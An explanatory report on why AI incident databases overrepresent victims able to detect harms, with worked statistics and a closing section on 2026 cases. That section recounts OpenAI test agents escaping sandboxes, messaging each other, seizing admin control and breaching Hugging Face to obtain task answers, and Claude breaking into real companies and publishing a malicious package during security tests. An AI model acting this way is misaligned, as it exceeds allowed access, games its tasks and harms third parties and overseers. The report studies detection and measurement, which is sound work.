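# Why AI incident records overrepresent well-defended victims

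## How a harm becomes an entry in an AI incident database

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. Examples include a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief with invented citations, and an AI program breaking into a company's network. Since about 2018, several groups have collected such events in public databases, modeled partly on the accident registers that helped make flying safer. Researchers and officials use these databases to judge which harms are common and which are growing. But the databases can include only harms that someone noticed, traced to an AI system and made public, and some victims are much better able to do this than others.

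### Four databases and their sources

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or belongs with an existing entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that an AI system played a meaningful causal part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but the number of entries is slightly lower because editors retire duplicates.

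A small group of people sends in most of the submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions in the spring of 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read that describe an incident, rather than searching for incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automatic collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD calls an event an "incident" if it caused actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to such harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial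 service groups some 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models pick out the incidents and hazards among those that concern AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 of them in mid-November 2026. Many of these entries do not record a distinct harm. In the spring, when the total stood at 14,530, more than a third were hazards, and the November entries include a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are also likely to be listed as a separate event. The OECD itself accurately labels the site a "media discourse monitor".

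A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes voluntary submissions and reviews them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC held 905 entries in May 2024, when the AIID held 657. AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, which excludes any harm that stays private.

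The MIT AI Incident Tracker, part of the MIT AI Risk Repository project, uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. It adds no events, so it isn't a fourth source of incidents. Any agreement between the tracker and the AIID is due to their containing the same cases.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass to enter an AI incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

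Two invented victims illustrate how the filters work. One is a freight company with 2,000 employees, a small security team and a year of stored logs, which are automatic records of activity on its computers. The other is a clinic with eleven employees. It calls a local technician when something breaks, and its computers overwrite their logs after a few days. On the same night, an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, gets into both networks. It copies the company's customer files and the clinic's patient files.

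**Detection** means that someone notices a harm or intrusion. At the freight company, an automatic alert flags a large transfer at three in the morning, and an analyst looks into it when she arrives. At the clinic, everything still works and no file is missing, because copying leaves the original in place. Most likely no one there notices, and the incident is never recorded. But suppose that two months later a patient complains of a caller who knew her prescriptions, and the manager realises that records have leaked.

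**Attribution** means establishing that an AI system caused the harm, and which one. For an intrusion, this usually depends on *reconstruction*, which means working out from logs and other traces what happened and in what order. The freight company's analysts can put the night's events in sequence, and they suspect an AI agent because of the speed and pattern of the activity, although they may never learn whose model it was. The clinic's technician finds no trace of what happened that night. He supposes that somebody stole a password, so he changes the passwords.

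*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that logs may capture too little, and that someone may corrupt or destroy them. It adds that even an investigator with privileged access may be unable to establish whether an AI system caused a harm, because that depends on whether the harm would have happened without the system.

**Recording** is the third stage of the funnel, in which someone creates a record of the harm and the record survives. For intrusions that order is a little misleading, because the traces needed for attribution must exist before anyone starts to look. A clinic that starts keeping logs after the patient complains won't have the earlier traces. The freight company had most of its record before it knew it needed one, and its analysts now add a written account, while the clinic has only an email to its technician.

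**Disclosure** requires the record to reach someone who will report it. The freight company's advantage is less clear at this stage. It can explain what happened, and the law may oblige it to tell its customers something, but it also has lawyers and a reputation to protect. It might publish a detailed account of the AI agent, or it might announce a "security incident" and leave AI out. The clinic can disclose a leak of patient data but has no reason to mention AI.

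**Capture** is the step in which a report enters the database. If a newspaper covers the freight company's account in English, a volunteer may well see it. A story in a small local paper, or in another language, is less likely to be seen. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents up to May 2024, and that the most frequent sources were British and American outlets, with the Guardian first. A single editor's searches can change which incidents are recorded. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. A cluster of Kosovan entries followed. Local journalists had already reported these harms, but hardly anyone outside the country had paid attention.

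**Scope** is the last filter. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor ask whether there is a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The freight company's published account could meet all five criteria. The clinic's leak fails on the identifiable system and its causal role, however real the harm to patients. The editors' ranking of evidence also favours the company. They rank regulators' notices, court filings, official investigations and company disclosures first, and a small clinic with nothing to investigate will seldom give rise to any of these.

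The scope rules also admit some failed attacks. An attempted intrusion can count as a near harm if a real target came credibly close to damage and something outside the AI system prevented it. Only a target that was monitoring its systems can report a failed attack, so this rule probably widens the company's lead over the clinic in recorded incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues use the funnel to rank harms roughly by how likely they are to be included. Acute, dramatic, plainly AI-related harms to "well-resourced", vocal, English-speaking victims are likely to be included, while slow and diffuse harms to marginalised or remote populations, with little or no institutional record, are unlikely to be. They add that the biases multiply from filter to filter, so modest differences at each can produce a large difference at the end. They give no numbers for the ranking, which rests on reasoning about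 how the databases work.

### What "well-defended" means

The freight company is a *well-defended* victim because it has monitoring, stored logs and people who can investigate, all of which matter for whether a harm is recorded. The term is narrower than "well-resourced". A film star whose face appears in a fraudulent advertisement is rich and vocal, but doesn't need logs to find out about the advertisement.

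This sense of "well-defended" also differs from the everyday one, which describes an organisation that attackers cannot easily enter. An organisation can be good at preventing attacks but bad at detecting them, or the reverse. A clinic that keeps its patient files on a computer with no internet connection has prevented many attacks but could still fail to notice the one that succeeds. A university network that is open to thousands of visitors but logs everything may suffer many intrusions and detect most of them.

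A victim's capacity to prevent harms reduces its number of entries because it suffers fewer harms, while its capacity to detect them makes each harm more likely to become an entry. The two capacities often occur together because money buys both, so counting entries by type of victim cannot separate their effects. An organisation that appears in the database only once can still be overrepresented relative to the harms it suffered.

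### Three kinds of missing case

The harms that never reach a database are missing for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some harms are never noticed, as the clinic's leak would not have been if the patient had not complained. A duty to report does not help in these cases, because victims cannot report a harm they do not know about. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected", but somebody must suspect a harm to allege it.

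Victims noticed other harms but did not trace them to AI. These may well appear in other statistics as ordinary breaches or fraud. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to count AI-enabled attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. For the year to October 2025, they found two matching entries in the AIID. Over the same period, the telecoms company Verizon, which compiles breach data from investigators, insurers and police, recorded 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance firms of all sizes. Neither Verizon nor any other source they could find broke the breaches down by AI involvement, so nobody can say how many of the 1,300 belong in an AI database.

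In the remaining cases, the victim understood the harm but kept it quiet. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that companies have little incentive, and often no obligation, to publish the problems they find in their own products, and that people who use AI against the rules at work or university tend to hide it. Large victims of cyberattacks also seem to be selective about what they disclose. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, about 87% of incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that these are the true rates. They think the firms handle lesser incidents internally and, when data has got out, call in the outside investigators whose cases supply Verizon's figures. The sample is small and covers all kinds of attacks, with or without AI, but it suggests that victims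 who can investigate an incident do not always make it public.

Harms that nobody noticed or traced to AI should be concentrated among victims like the clinic, while harms that the victim kept quiet should be concentrated among victims like the freight company, since a victim must know about a harm to conceal it. These effects bias the records in opposite directions, and the funnel alone doesn't show which is larger.

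### What editors and users say about the bias

The people who run the databases acknowledge much of this. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms to marginalised groups or inside private organisations. They warn that a lack of records for a sector or country is not evidence that it has had no incidents. The OECD accepts that its entries probably cover only some of the world's incidents and hazards, and the MIT AI Risk Repository team calls some sampling bias inevitable when reporting is voluntary.

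Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 AIID incidents and concluded that they are neither a complete nor a representative set of AI harms. The paper says such data typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence". It attributes the bias mainly to the media's preference for surprising and controversial stories, and to the small share of published stories that people submit to the database. Li and colleagues, who analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI, expect sensational and easily understood harms such as deepfakes to be overreported. Most of these remarks concern what happens once somebody knows about a harm. The victim's ability to notice it gets much less attention, although Mengesha and colleagues list detection among the biases.

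The emphasis on the media is reasonable because most entries in the AIID describe harms that people can notice without any monitoring. Richards and colleagues found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life, 35% harmed users of the system and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with some incidents in more than one group. Of the 148 entries that Atherton reported for May to July 2026, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and only 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. Someone who loses her savings to a cloned voice will generally notice that the money has gone, so the harm can pass the first filter, though she may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Well-defended organisations therefore do not dominate the record as a whole.

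The claim to be tested is narrower and covers only AI harms that are hard to notice without monitoring, as many intrusions are. It is that a well-defended victim of such a harm is more likely to end up in the record than a victim of the same harm who has no monitoring, logs or investigators. The claim would fail if well-defended victims kept quiet often enough to offset their advantage in detecting harms, or if outsiders, such as the police or AI developers, regularly found the other victims and made those cases public.

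## How unequal detection distorts counts, rates and trends

How far a record misleads depends on three quantities. For any group of organisations, let n be the number of organisations, h the harm rate (the share that suffer a harm in a given year) and q the *recording probability*, the chance that a harm, once it has happened, ends up in the record. If no organisation suffers more than one harm a year, then

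recorded cases = n × h × q.

The number of entries in an incident record is the number of harms multiplied by the share that get recorded, so readers can't tell from the count alone how many harms occurred. Eighteen entries could mean 18 harms, all of them recorded, or 600 harms, of which 3% were recorded.

q is the product of the chances of passing each of the six filters, so a group that is 1.6 times as likely as another to pass each one is almost 17 times as likely to reach the record.

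### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe 1,000 well-defended organisations and 10,000 poorly defended ones, which suffer harm three times as often but notice, explain and publish very little of it.

| | Well-defended | Poorly defended | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (n) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Harm rate (h) | 2% | 6% | 5.6% |
| Harms (n × h) | 20 | 600 | 620 |
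| Recording probability (q) | 50% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Recorded cases (n × h × q) | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Recorded cases per 100 organisations | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The well-defended organisations make up 3% of those harmed but 36% of the entries in the record. Dividing entries by the number of organisations in each group doesn't correct this distortion. It gives 1.0 entries per 100 well-defended organisations and 0.18 per 100 others, so the well-defended look 5.6 times as likely to suffer harm when they are actually one third as likely.

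A group's share of the record is its nhq divided by the total of nhq over all groups. Its share of the harm is its nh divided by the total of nh. Dividing the first share by the second, the group's own n and h cancel, which leaves

share of record ÷ share of harm = q ÷ average q,

where the average runs over all harms (28 ÷ 620, or 4.5%, in the example). A group is therefore overrepresented relative to its share of harm exactly when its q is above that average, whatever its harm rate. With only two groups, the average always lies between the two values of q, so the group with the higher q is always the overrepresented one. Overrepresented doesn't mean most numerous, though. Poorly defended victims still account for 18 of the 28 entries, and a database full of small victims can be tilted towards large ones.

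Public records of ordinary cyberattacks were skewed in a similar way before AI agents became a concern. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) describes them as heavily biased towards incidents that victims must disclose and large, media-reported incidents at major organisations.

There is also some evidence that part of the difference arises at detection. Biancotti (2017), in *Cyber attacks*, used a Bank of Italy survey of 4,271 firms with at least 20 employees, of which 30.2% said that a cyberattack had affected them in the past year. Small, low-tech and southern firms answered the question more readily than others but reported fewer attacks, and she inferred that many lacked the skill to notice them. As a proxy for low detection ability, she used whether the respondent had not heard of a transatlantic trade treaty that was constantly in the news. She replaced those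 respondents' "no attacks" answers with predictions based on the other firms. This added about 6 percentage points to the attack rate of firms with 20 to 49 employees and about 2 points to that of firms with 500 or more. The proxy is loose, and the gap is far smaller than in the worked example, but it is in the expected direction.

### Which defences seem to work

Monitoring can reduce harm while raising the recorded rate of harm, which would make it look dangerous to someone who took the recorded rates at face value. Suppose a poorly defended group buys monitoring, and its harm rate falls from 6% to 4% while the probability that a harm is recorded rises from 3% to 30%. The group suffers a third fewer harms, but its recorded rate rises from 0.18 to 1.2 per 100 organisations, nearly seven times as high.

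Cybersecurity researchers have repeatedly encountered this pattern. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show how simple statistics produce the spurious result that firms that spend more on security, or install more updates, suffer more compromises. When studies account for the threats firms face and their exposure to them, security does help explain which firms are compromised.

Unequal detection is only one possible reason for the pattern. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) found that Canadian firms that had adopted more digital tools spent more on security (a correlation of 0.16) and were slightly more likely to report an incident (0.08). The paper attributes this to exposure, since a firm with more technology gives attackers more targets. Better detection could produce the same two correlations. But the more digital firms were also more likely to have paid a ransom, with a higher correlation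 of 0.27. That is hard to attribute to detection, because any firm that pays a ransom must have noticed the attack, although the more digital firms may also have had more money to pay with.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* points out that many firms invest in security because they have just been attacked, which could also explain why well-defended firms report more incidents. That study, of Israeli firms, addresses the problem with an instrumental variable, a source of differences in security that the incidents did not cause, drawn from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. This method corrects for firms investing after an attack, but not for firms noticing more attacks because they have invested. Studies that rely on reported incidents may therefore still understate how much security helps.

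### How fast victims find intrusions

The security industry measures how quickly intrusions are detected by "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's 2025 investigations.

An intrusion that nobody discovers has no dwell time, so it cannot count toward the median. In the worked example, if the unrecorded harms are also undiscovered, the 14-day median leaves out over 95% of cases. The median over all harms would then be undefined, because most victims never find out.

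Better detection can also raise the median time to discovery. If five intrusions came to light after 2, 5, 11, 20 and 40 days, the median is 11. If an investigator with better tools then finds a sixth that had lasted 200 days, the median rises to 15.5, though nobody has become slower at detecting intrusions. The increase in Mandiant's median may reflect more patient intruders, as the firm's account of espionage groups suggests, or better searching for old intrusions, and the median alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

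### Rising counts without rising harm

A change in the recording probability q over time produces a false trend. If q rises from 3% to 9% for the poorly defended organisations, their entries rise from 18 to 54 and the whole record grows from 28 to 64, although the number of harms is still 620. The count can even rise while harm falls. If the harm rate of the poorly defended organisations also halves over the same period, total harms fall from 620 to 320, but the record still grows from 28 to 37.

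Such changes in q could happen if monitoring gets cheaper or an editor starts to search another country's local press, as Atherton did with Kosovo.

The distortion probably runs in the other direction in the breach data that Mengesha and colleagues took from Verizon. Confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers doubt that attacks on large firms really fell. The organisations that supply Verizon with cases change from year to year, and in both years most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size.

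### Estimating harm and exposure separately

A rising count may also mean only that more people are using AI. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to distinguish wider use from a change in danger. The analyst first fixes a question of the form "among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many suffer this event per year?" and then estimates total harm and total exposure (opportunities for that harm to occur) in each of two periods. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has risen.

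The classification combines the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. When exposure is rising, the label is "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the label is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "receding" if it is also falling. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst declares the question unclassifiable.

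Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. They classify the trend as mitigating, but give that classification a probability of only 59% after allowing for error in the estimates.

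Incident databases contributed little to these numbers. The harm estimates are based mainly on figures OpenAI published about its own users and models, which don't depend on whether a victim noticed anything. For driverless cars, the harm data are crash reports that an American regulator requires companies to file. Reported crashes rose from 537 to 1,021 between 2024 and 2025, but the estimated distance driven grew faster, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A crash that triggers an airbag is easy to detect, and companies had to report such crashes in both years, so q was probably high and fairly steady.

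When the sources are poor, the method also depends on the argument that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods under "a fixed measurement protocol". In terms of the formula, the recorded trend is the true trend multiplied by the ratio of q in the second period to q in the first, and this ratio is 1 if q has not changed.

This is correct for a single group, but the condition is hard to meet. Searching the same database in the same way each year keeps only the last filters constant. Detection can still change, for example if a clinic buys monitoring between searches.

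Recorded trends can mislead even when each group's q stays constant. Suppose q remains at 50% for the well-defended and 3% for the poorly defended, as in the worked example, while harms fall from 20 to 10 in the first group and rise from 600 to 660 in the second. Total harm rises by 8%, but recorded cases fall by 11%, from 28 to about 25, because a larger share of the harm now falls on organisations that seldom report it. The biases cancel only if the division of harm between the groups also stays constant, or if the analyst tracks each group separately. Separate tracking is difficult with Verizon's data because the size of many firms is unknown.

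Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Exposure here would be the number of attacks, including failed and undetected ones, and no public source comes close to counting them. Their decision seems right, but it means the method yields no trend for the kind of harm where unequal detection matters most.

### Incident indices and insurance prices

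Insurers want a measure of whether AI is becoming safer per use, like road deaths per mile for driving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to construct one. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in the market.

Their incident index averages four series: entries on generative AI in the AIID, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as banned accounts and reports of illegal content. From 2023 to 2025 it grew by roughly 100% a year. A similar index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the period. They treat this as a sign that the technology is maturing, but warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

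The ratio is closer to harm per use multiplied by q, the recording probability. A fall of 80% could come from safer systems, from q dropping to a fifth of its earlier level, or from some of each. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They also note an opposite bias, since companies that invest in detection find more violations. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so on that comparison the ratio barely fell.

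The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that each left out one or two series. This test guards against a result driven by a single odd source, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of the sources share, such as declining interest in ordinary failures.

Unequal detection could also distort the price each customer pays. The premium formula starts from the severity of a loss, its probability and the amount of AI use, then adjusts for features such as the type of system and the sector. In the worked example, an insurer that took the probability from recorded cases would charge well-defended customers 5.6 times as much as poorly defended ones for the same cover, even though the well-defended customers suffer a third as many harms. Many well-defended customers would decline to buy, leaving the insurer with the worse risks, a problem known as adverse selection.

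An insurer pays for claims, and a customer who never notices a loss never makes one, so a poorly defended customer may really be cheap to insure for a while. But patients may sue when a leak is finally discovered, and a customer who installs monitoring will start claiming for losses it would once have missed. Trout and colleagues recommend estimating probability by testing each customer's AI system, because loss data go out of date quickly in this field. The test results also don't depend on what past victims noticed, although the tests cover only the customer's own AI and not an intruder's.

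### Bounding the answer

Another response is to estimate the range of rates that the data allow instead of a single rate. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach, now called partial identification, in 1989. When some people do not answer a survey, the lowest possible rate is the one that would result if none of them had suffered the harm, and the highest is the one that would result if all of them had. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of this range equals the share of people who did not answer.

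In the Italian survey, for example, 30.2% of firms reported an attack and 9.4% gave no answer, so the true rate lies between 30.2% and 39.6% if the answers are correct. The range is 29.2% to 36.8% for the smallest firms and 34.8% to 60.7% for the largest, which skipped the question much more often. Because these ranges overlap, the survey does not show, without further assumptions, which size of firm suffered more attacks.

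Incident databases are in a much worse position, because nobody has asked the organisations missing from them whether they were harmed. With 18 entries for 10,000 poorly defended organisations, the harm rate could be anything from 0.18% to 100%. A larger database of the same kind would hardly help, because this problem is distinct from that of a small sample, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 but dropped them because they were often so wide. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases, with a range that widens as the unreported share grows, but they do not calculate any figures.

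The usual way to get a single number is to assume that data are missing at random. Here that would mean assuming that q is the same for both groups, which would rule out the difference being examined.

Putting limits on q is more useful. Researchers faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested and those who had were not typical. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) shows how to derive a range for infections from plausible limits on how selective the testing was and how many infections the tests caught, without guessing the total in advance.

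In the worked example, suppose experts agree only that q lies between 30% and 80% for the well-defended and between 1% and 5% for the poorly defended. The 10 entries then imply a harm rate of 1.3% to 3.3%, and the 18 entries imply one of 3.6% to 18%. These ranges do not overlap, so the poorly defended must have the higher harm rate, even though their raw rate is lower. If q for the poorly defended could be as high as 10%, their range would start at 1.8%, and either group could have the higher rate. The poorly defended have the higher rate if a harm to a well-defended organisation is more than 5.6 times as likely to reach the record as a harm to a poorly defended one, because the raw rate for the well-defended is 5.6 times as high.

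Expert opinion is a weak basis for setting the limits on q. Better sources would be capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists, or canaries, which are decoy files and systems that show how often a group notices an intruder.

### When the tilt disappears

If both groups detect harms equally well and the later filters treat them alike, the ratio of q to its average is 1 and each group's share of the record matches its share of harm. Among intrusions, ransomware comes closest to equal detection, because the attacker has to contact the victim to collect the money. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker, compared with 14% across all its cases.

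Outsiders can also detect harms. In 34% of Mandiant's cases, an external party such as the police or another company alerted the victim, down from 43% the year before. Even a little outside detection greatly reduces the overrepresentation of well-defended victims. Suppose that in the worked example outsiders find 10% of all harms, regardless of who the victim is, and that every harm anyone finds enters the record. Then q rises from 50% to 55% for the well-defended and from 3% to almost 13% for the poorly defended. The well-defended share of the record drops from 36% to 13%, against a true share of 3%. If outsiders find 60% of harms, it drops to 4%, close to the true share.

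Mandiant's percentages describe cases that led to a professional investigation, so they may not apply to clinics and small firms. Outsiders may also be quicker to warn a bank than a clinic.

The remaining possibility is that well-defended victims detect more incidents but disclose fewer of them. To remove the tilt in the worked example, they would have to suppress 94% of the cases they now make public. Smaller differences in detection would take much less silence to offset, and the Italian survey shows how that might happen. Biancotti treated every firm that skipped the question about attacks as a victim unwilling to admit it. She had some reason to, since the largest firms skipped it more than five times as often as a neighbouring question about how they organised their security. On that assumption, about 26% of the largest firms and 8% of the smallest concealed attacks, a gap that far outweighs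 the difference in detection. The smallest firms then reported about 68% of the attacks on them and the largest only 55%, so a record built from their answers would underrepresent large firms. If the firms that skipped the question had suffered no attacks, the smallest firms would have reported roughly 83% and the largest 94%, and the record would overrepresent large firms.

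## What developers' logs showed about victims who had not noticed

Measuring how often victims miss an intrusion requires a list of intrusions that doesn't depend on victims noticing them. Companies that develop AI models have something close to this. When an AI agent runs on a developer's computers, the developer can keep a transcript of its work, including the commands it sent to other people's systems and the replies. This *developer-side log* exists whether or not the victim noticed the intrusion. A researcher could ask the victim of each intrusion in the log whether it already knew. The share that did would estimate the chance of passing the first filter, detection. Comparing that share between victims with and without monitoring would test the claim directly.

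Developers searched their logs in the summer of 2026 to find out whether their own models had broken into anything. They did not set out to run such a test, but their findings come closer to one than anything in the incident databases.

### The intrusion that the victim noticed first

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a security flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get the answers. On 8 July some of them reached the internet. Several inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, might host the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they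 entered Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had left exposed online.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring uses a language model to pick out the real warnings among its daily security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to an intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

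Hugging Face then used language models to analyze the full attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events. The models rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run privately, and ran it on its own computers.

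Few victims could have done all this. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether smaller organisations had any hope of analysing such an attack, and another replied that the necessary hardware "does not cost a fortune". But a victim would also need a complete log and someone who knew how to analyse it, and the clinic in the earlier example had neither.

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it still did not know which model the system used, or whether that model was commercial or open-weight.

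### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had the rest of the explanation and had already received several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and leave messages for other agents in a shared software store. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI closed that route and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out on 8 July.

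None of these alerts concerned Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began following up an alert about agents' activity on the company's own computers, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

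OpenAI connected its models to the breach only after Hugging Face had published, but the publication did not trigger the alert. OpenAI would probably have found the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Hugging Face's own investigation allowed quick confirmation because its records matched OpenAI's. A victim without logs could not have checked the developer's account of what had happened.

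OpenAI's record also shows why it is hard to tell how well defended an organisation is. The company had monitoring, logs and investigators, and its tools raised alerts, but its managers did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another until after the harm was done. An alert leads to detection only if somebody interprets it correctly, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well an organisation does that.

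### The other parties in the same attack

The agents also used two smaller parties on the way to Hugging Face. One was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agents took it over as a base. The other had an account on a service OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says it found no evidence of damage to the service itself.

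OpenAI does not say in its account of these two cases whether the customer or the account holder had noticed anything. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog (Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*), Modal's chief technology officer says only that the agent had used the customer's application and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

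Public accounts of this incident name Hugging Face as the victim and give a detailed history, while the others appear as "a Modal customer" and a user of an unnamed service. Hugging Face also suffered by far the most serious intrusion, so its prominence is not due only to good monitoring. But if the agents had stopped at the Modal customer's application, probably no one outside OpenAI would have heard of the incident.

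### The organisations that Anthropic had to tell

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to start searching its own transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found six runs in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, amounting to three incidents.

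All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude broke into the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

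In the second, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Its scanner leaked login details, which Claude used to get into more of the company's systems.

In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

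Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached "had not previously detected the activity or contacted us". At the end of the post, Anthropic writes that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it was still trying to reach the third and can hardly have known what that organisation had noticed. The safe figure is therefore two out of two. In a September assessment, Anthropic says that it has notified everyone affected, but it does not say in its summary of the incidents what the third organisation knew.

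The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so one of these victims may have gone about three months without noticing. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, yet the two organisations did not notice the intrusions. A criminal who hid the evidence would be even harder to notice.

Anthropic doesn't say which two organisations it reached or what monitoring they had, so it is unclear how far the finding supports the claim about well-defended victims. If one was the security company, then a business that examines other people's software failed to notice an intruder in its own database. That would still show that intrusions go unnoticed, but it would weaken the assumption that skilled staff and good tools reliably detect them. If both were small firms without monitoring, the result would be what the claim predicts.

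### What the first search missed

Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to look through the transcripts, missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Among them was a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had therefore found at most three quarters of the cases, and Anthropic had taken about seven months to notice the fourth.

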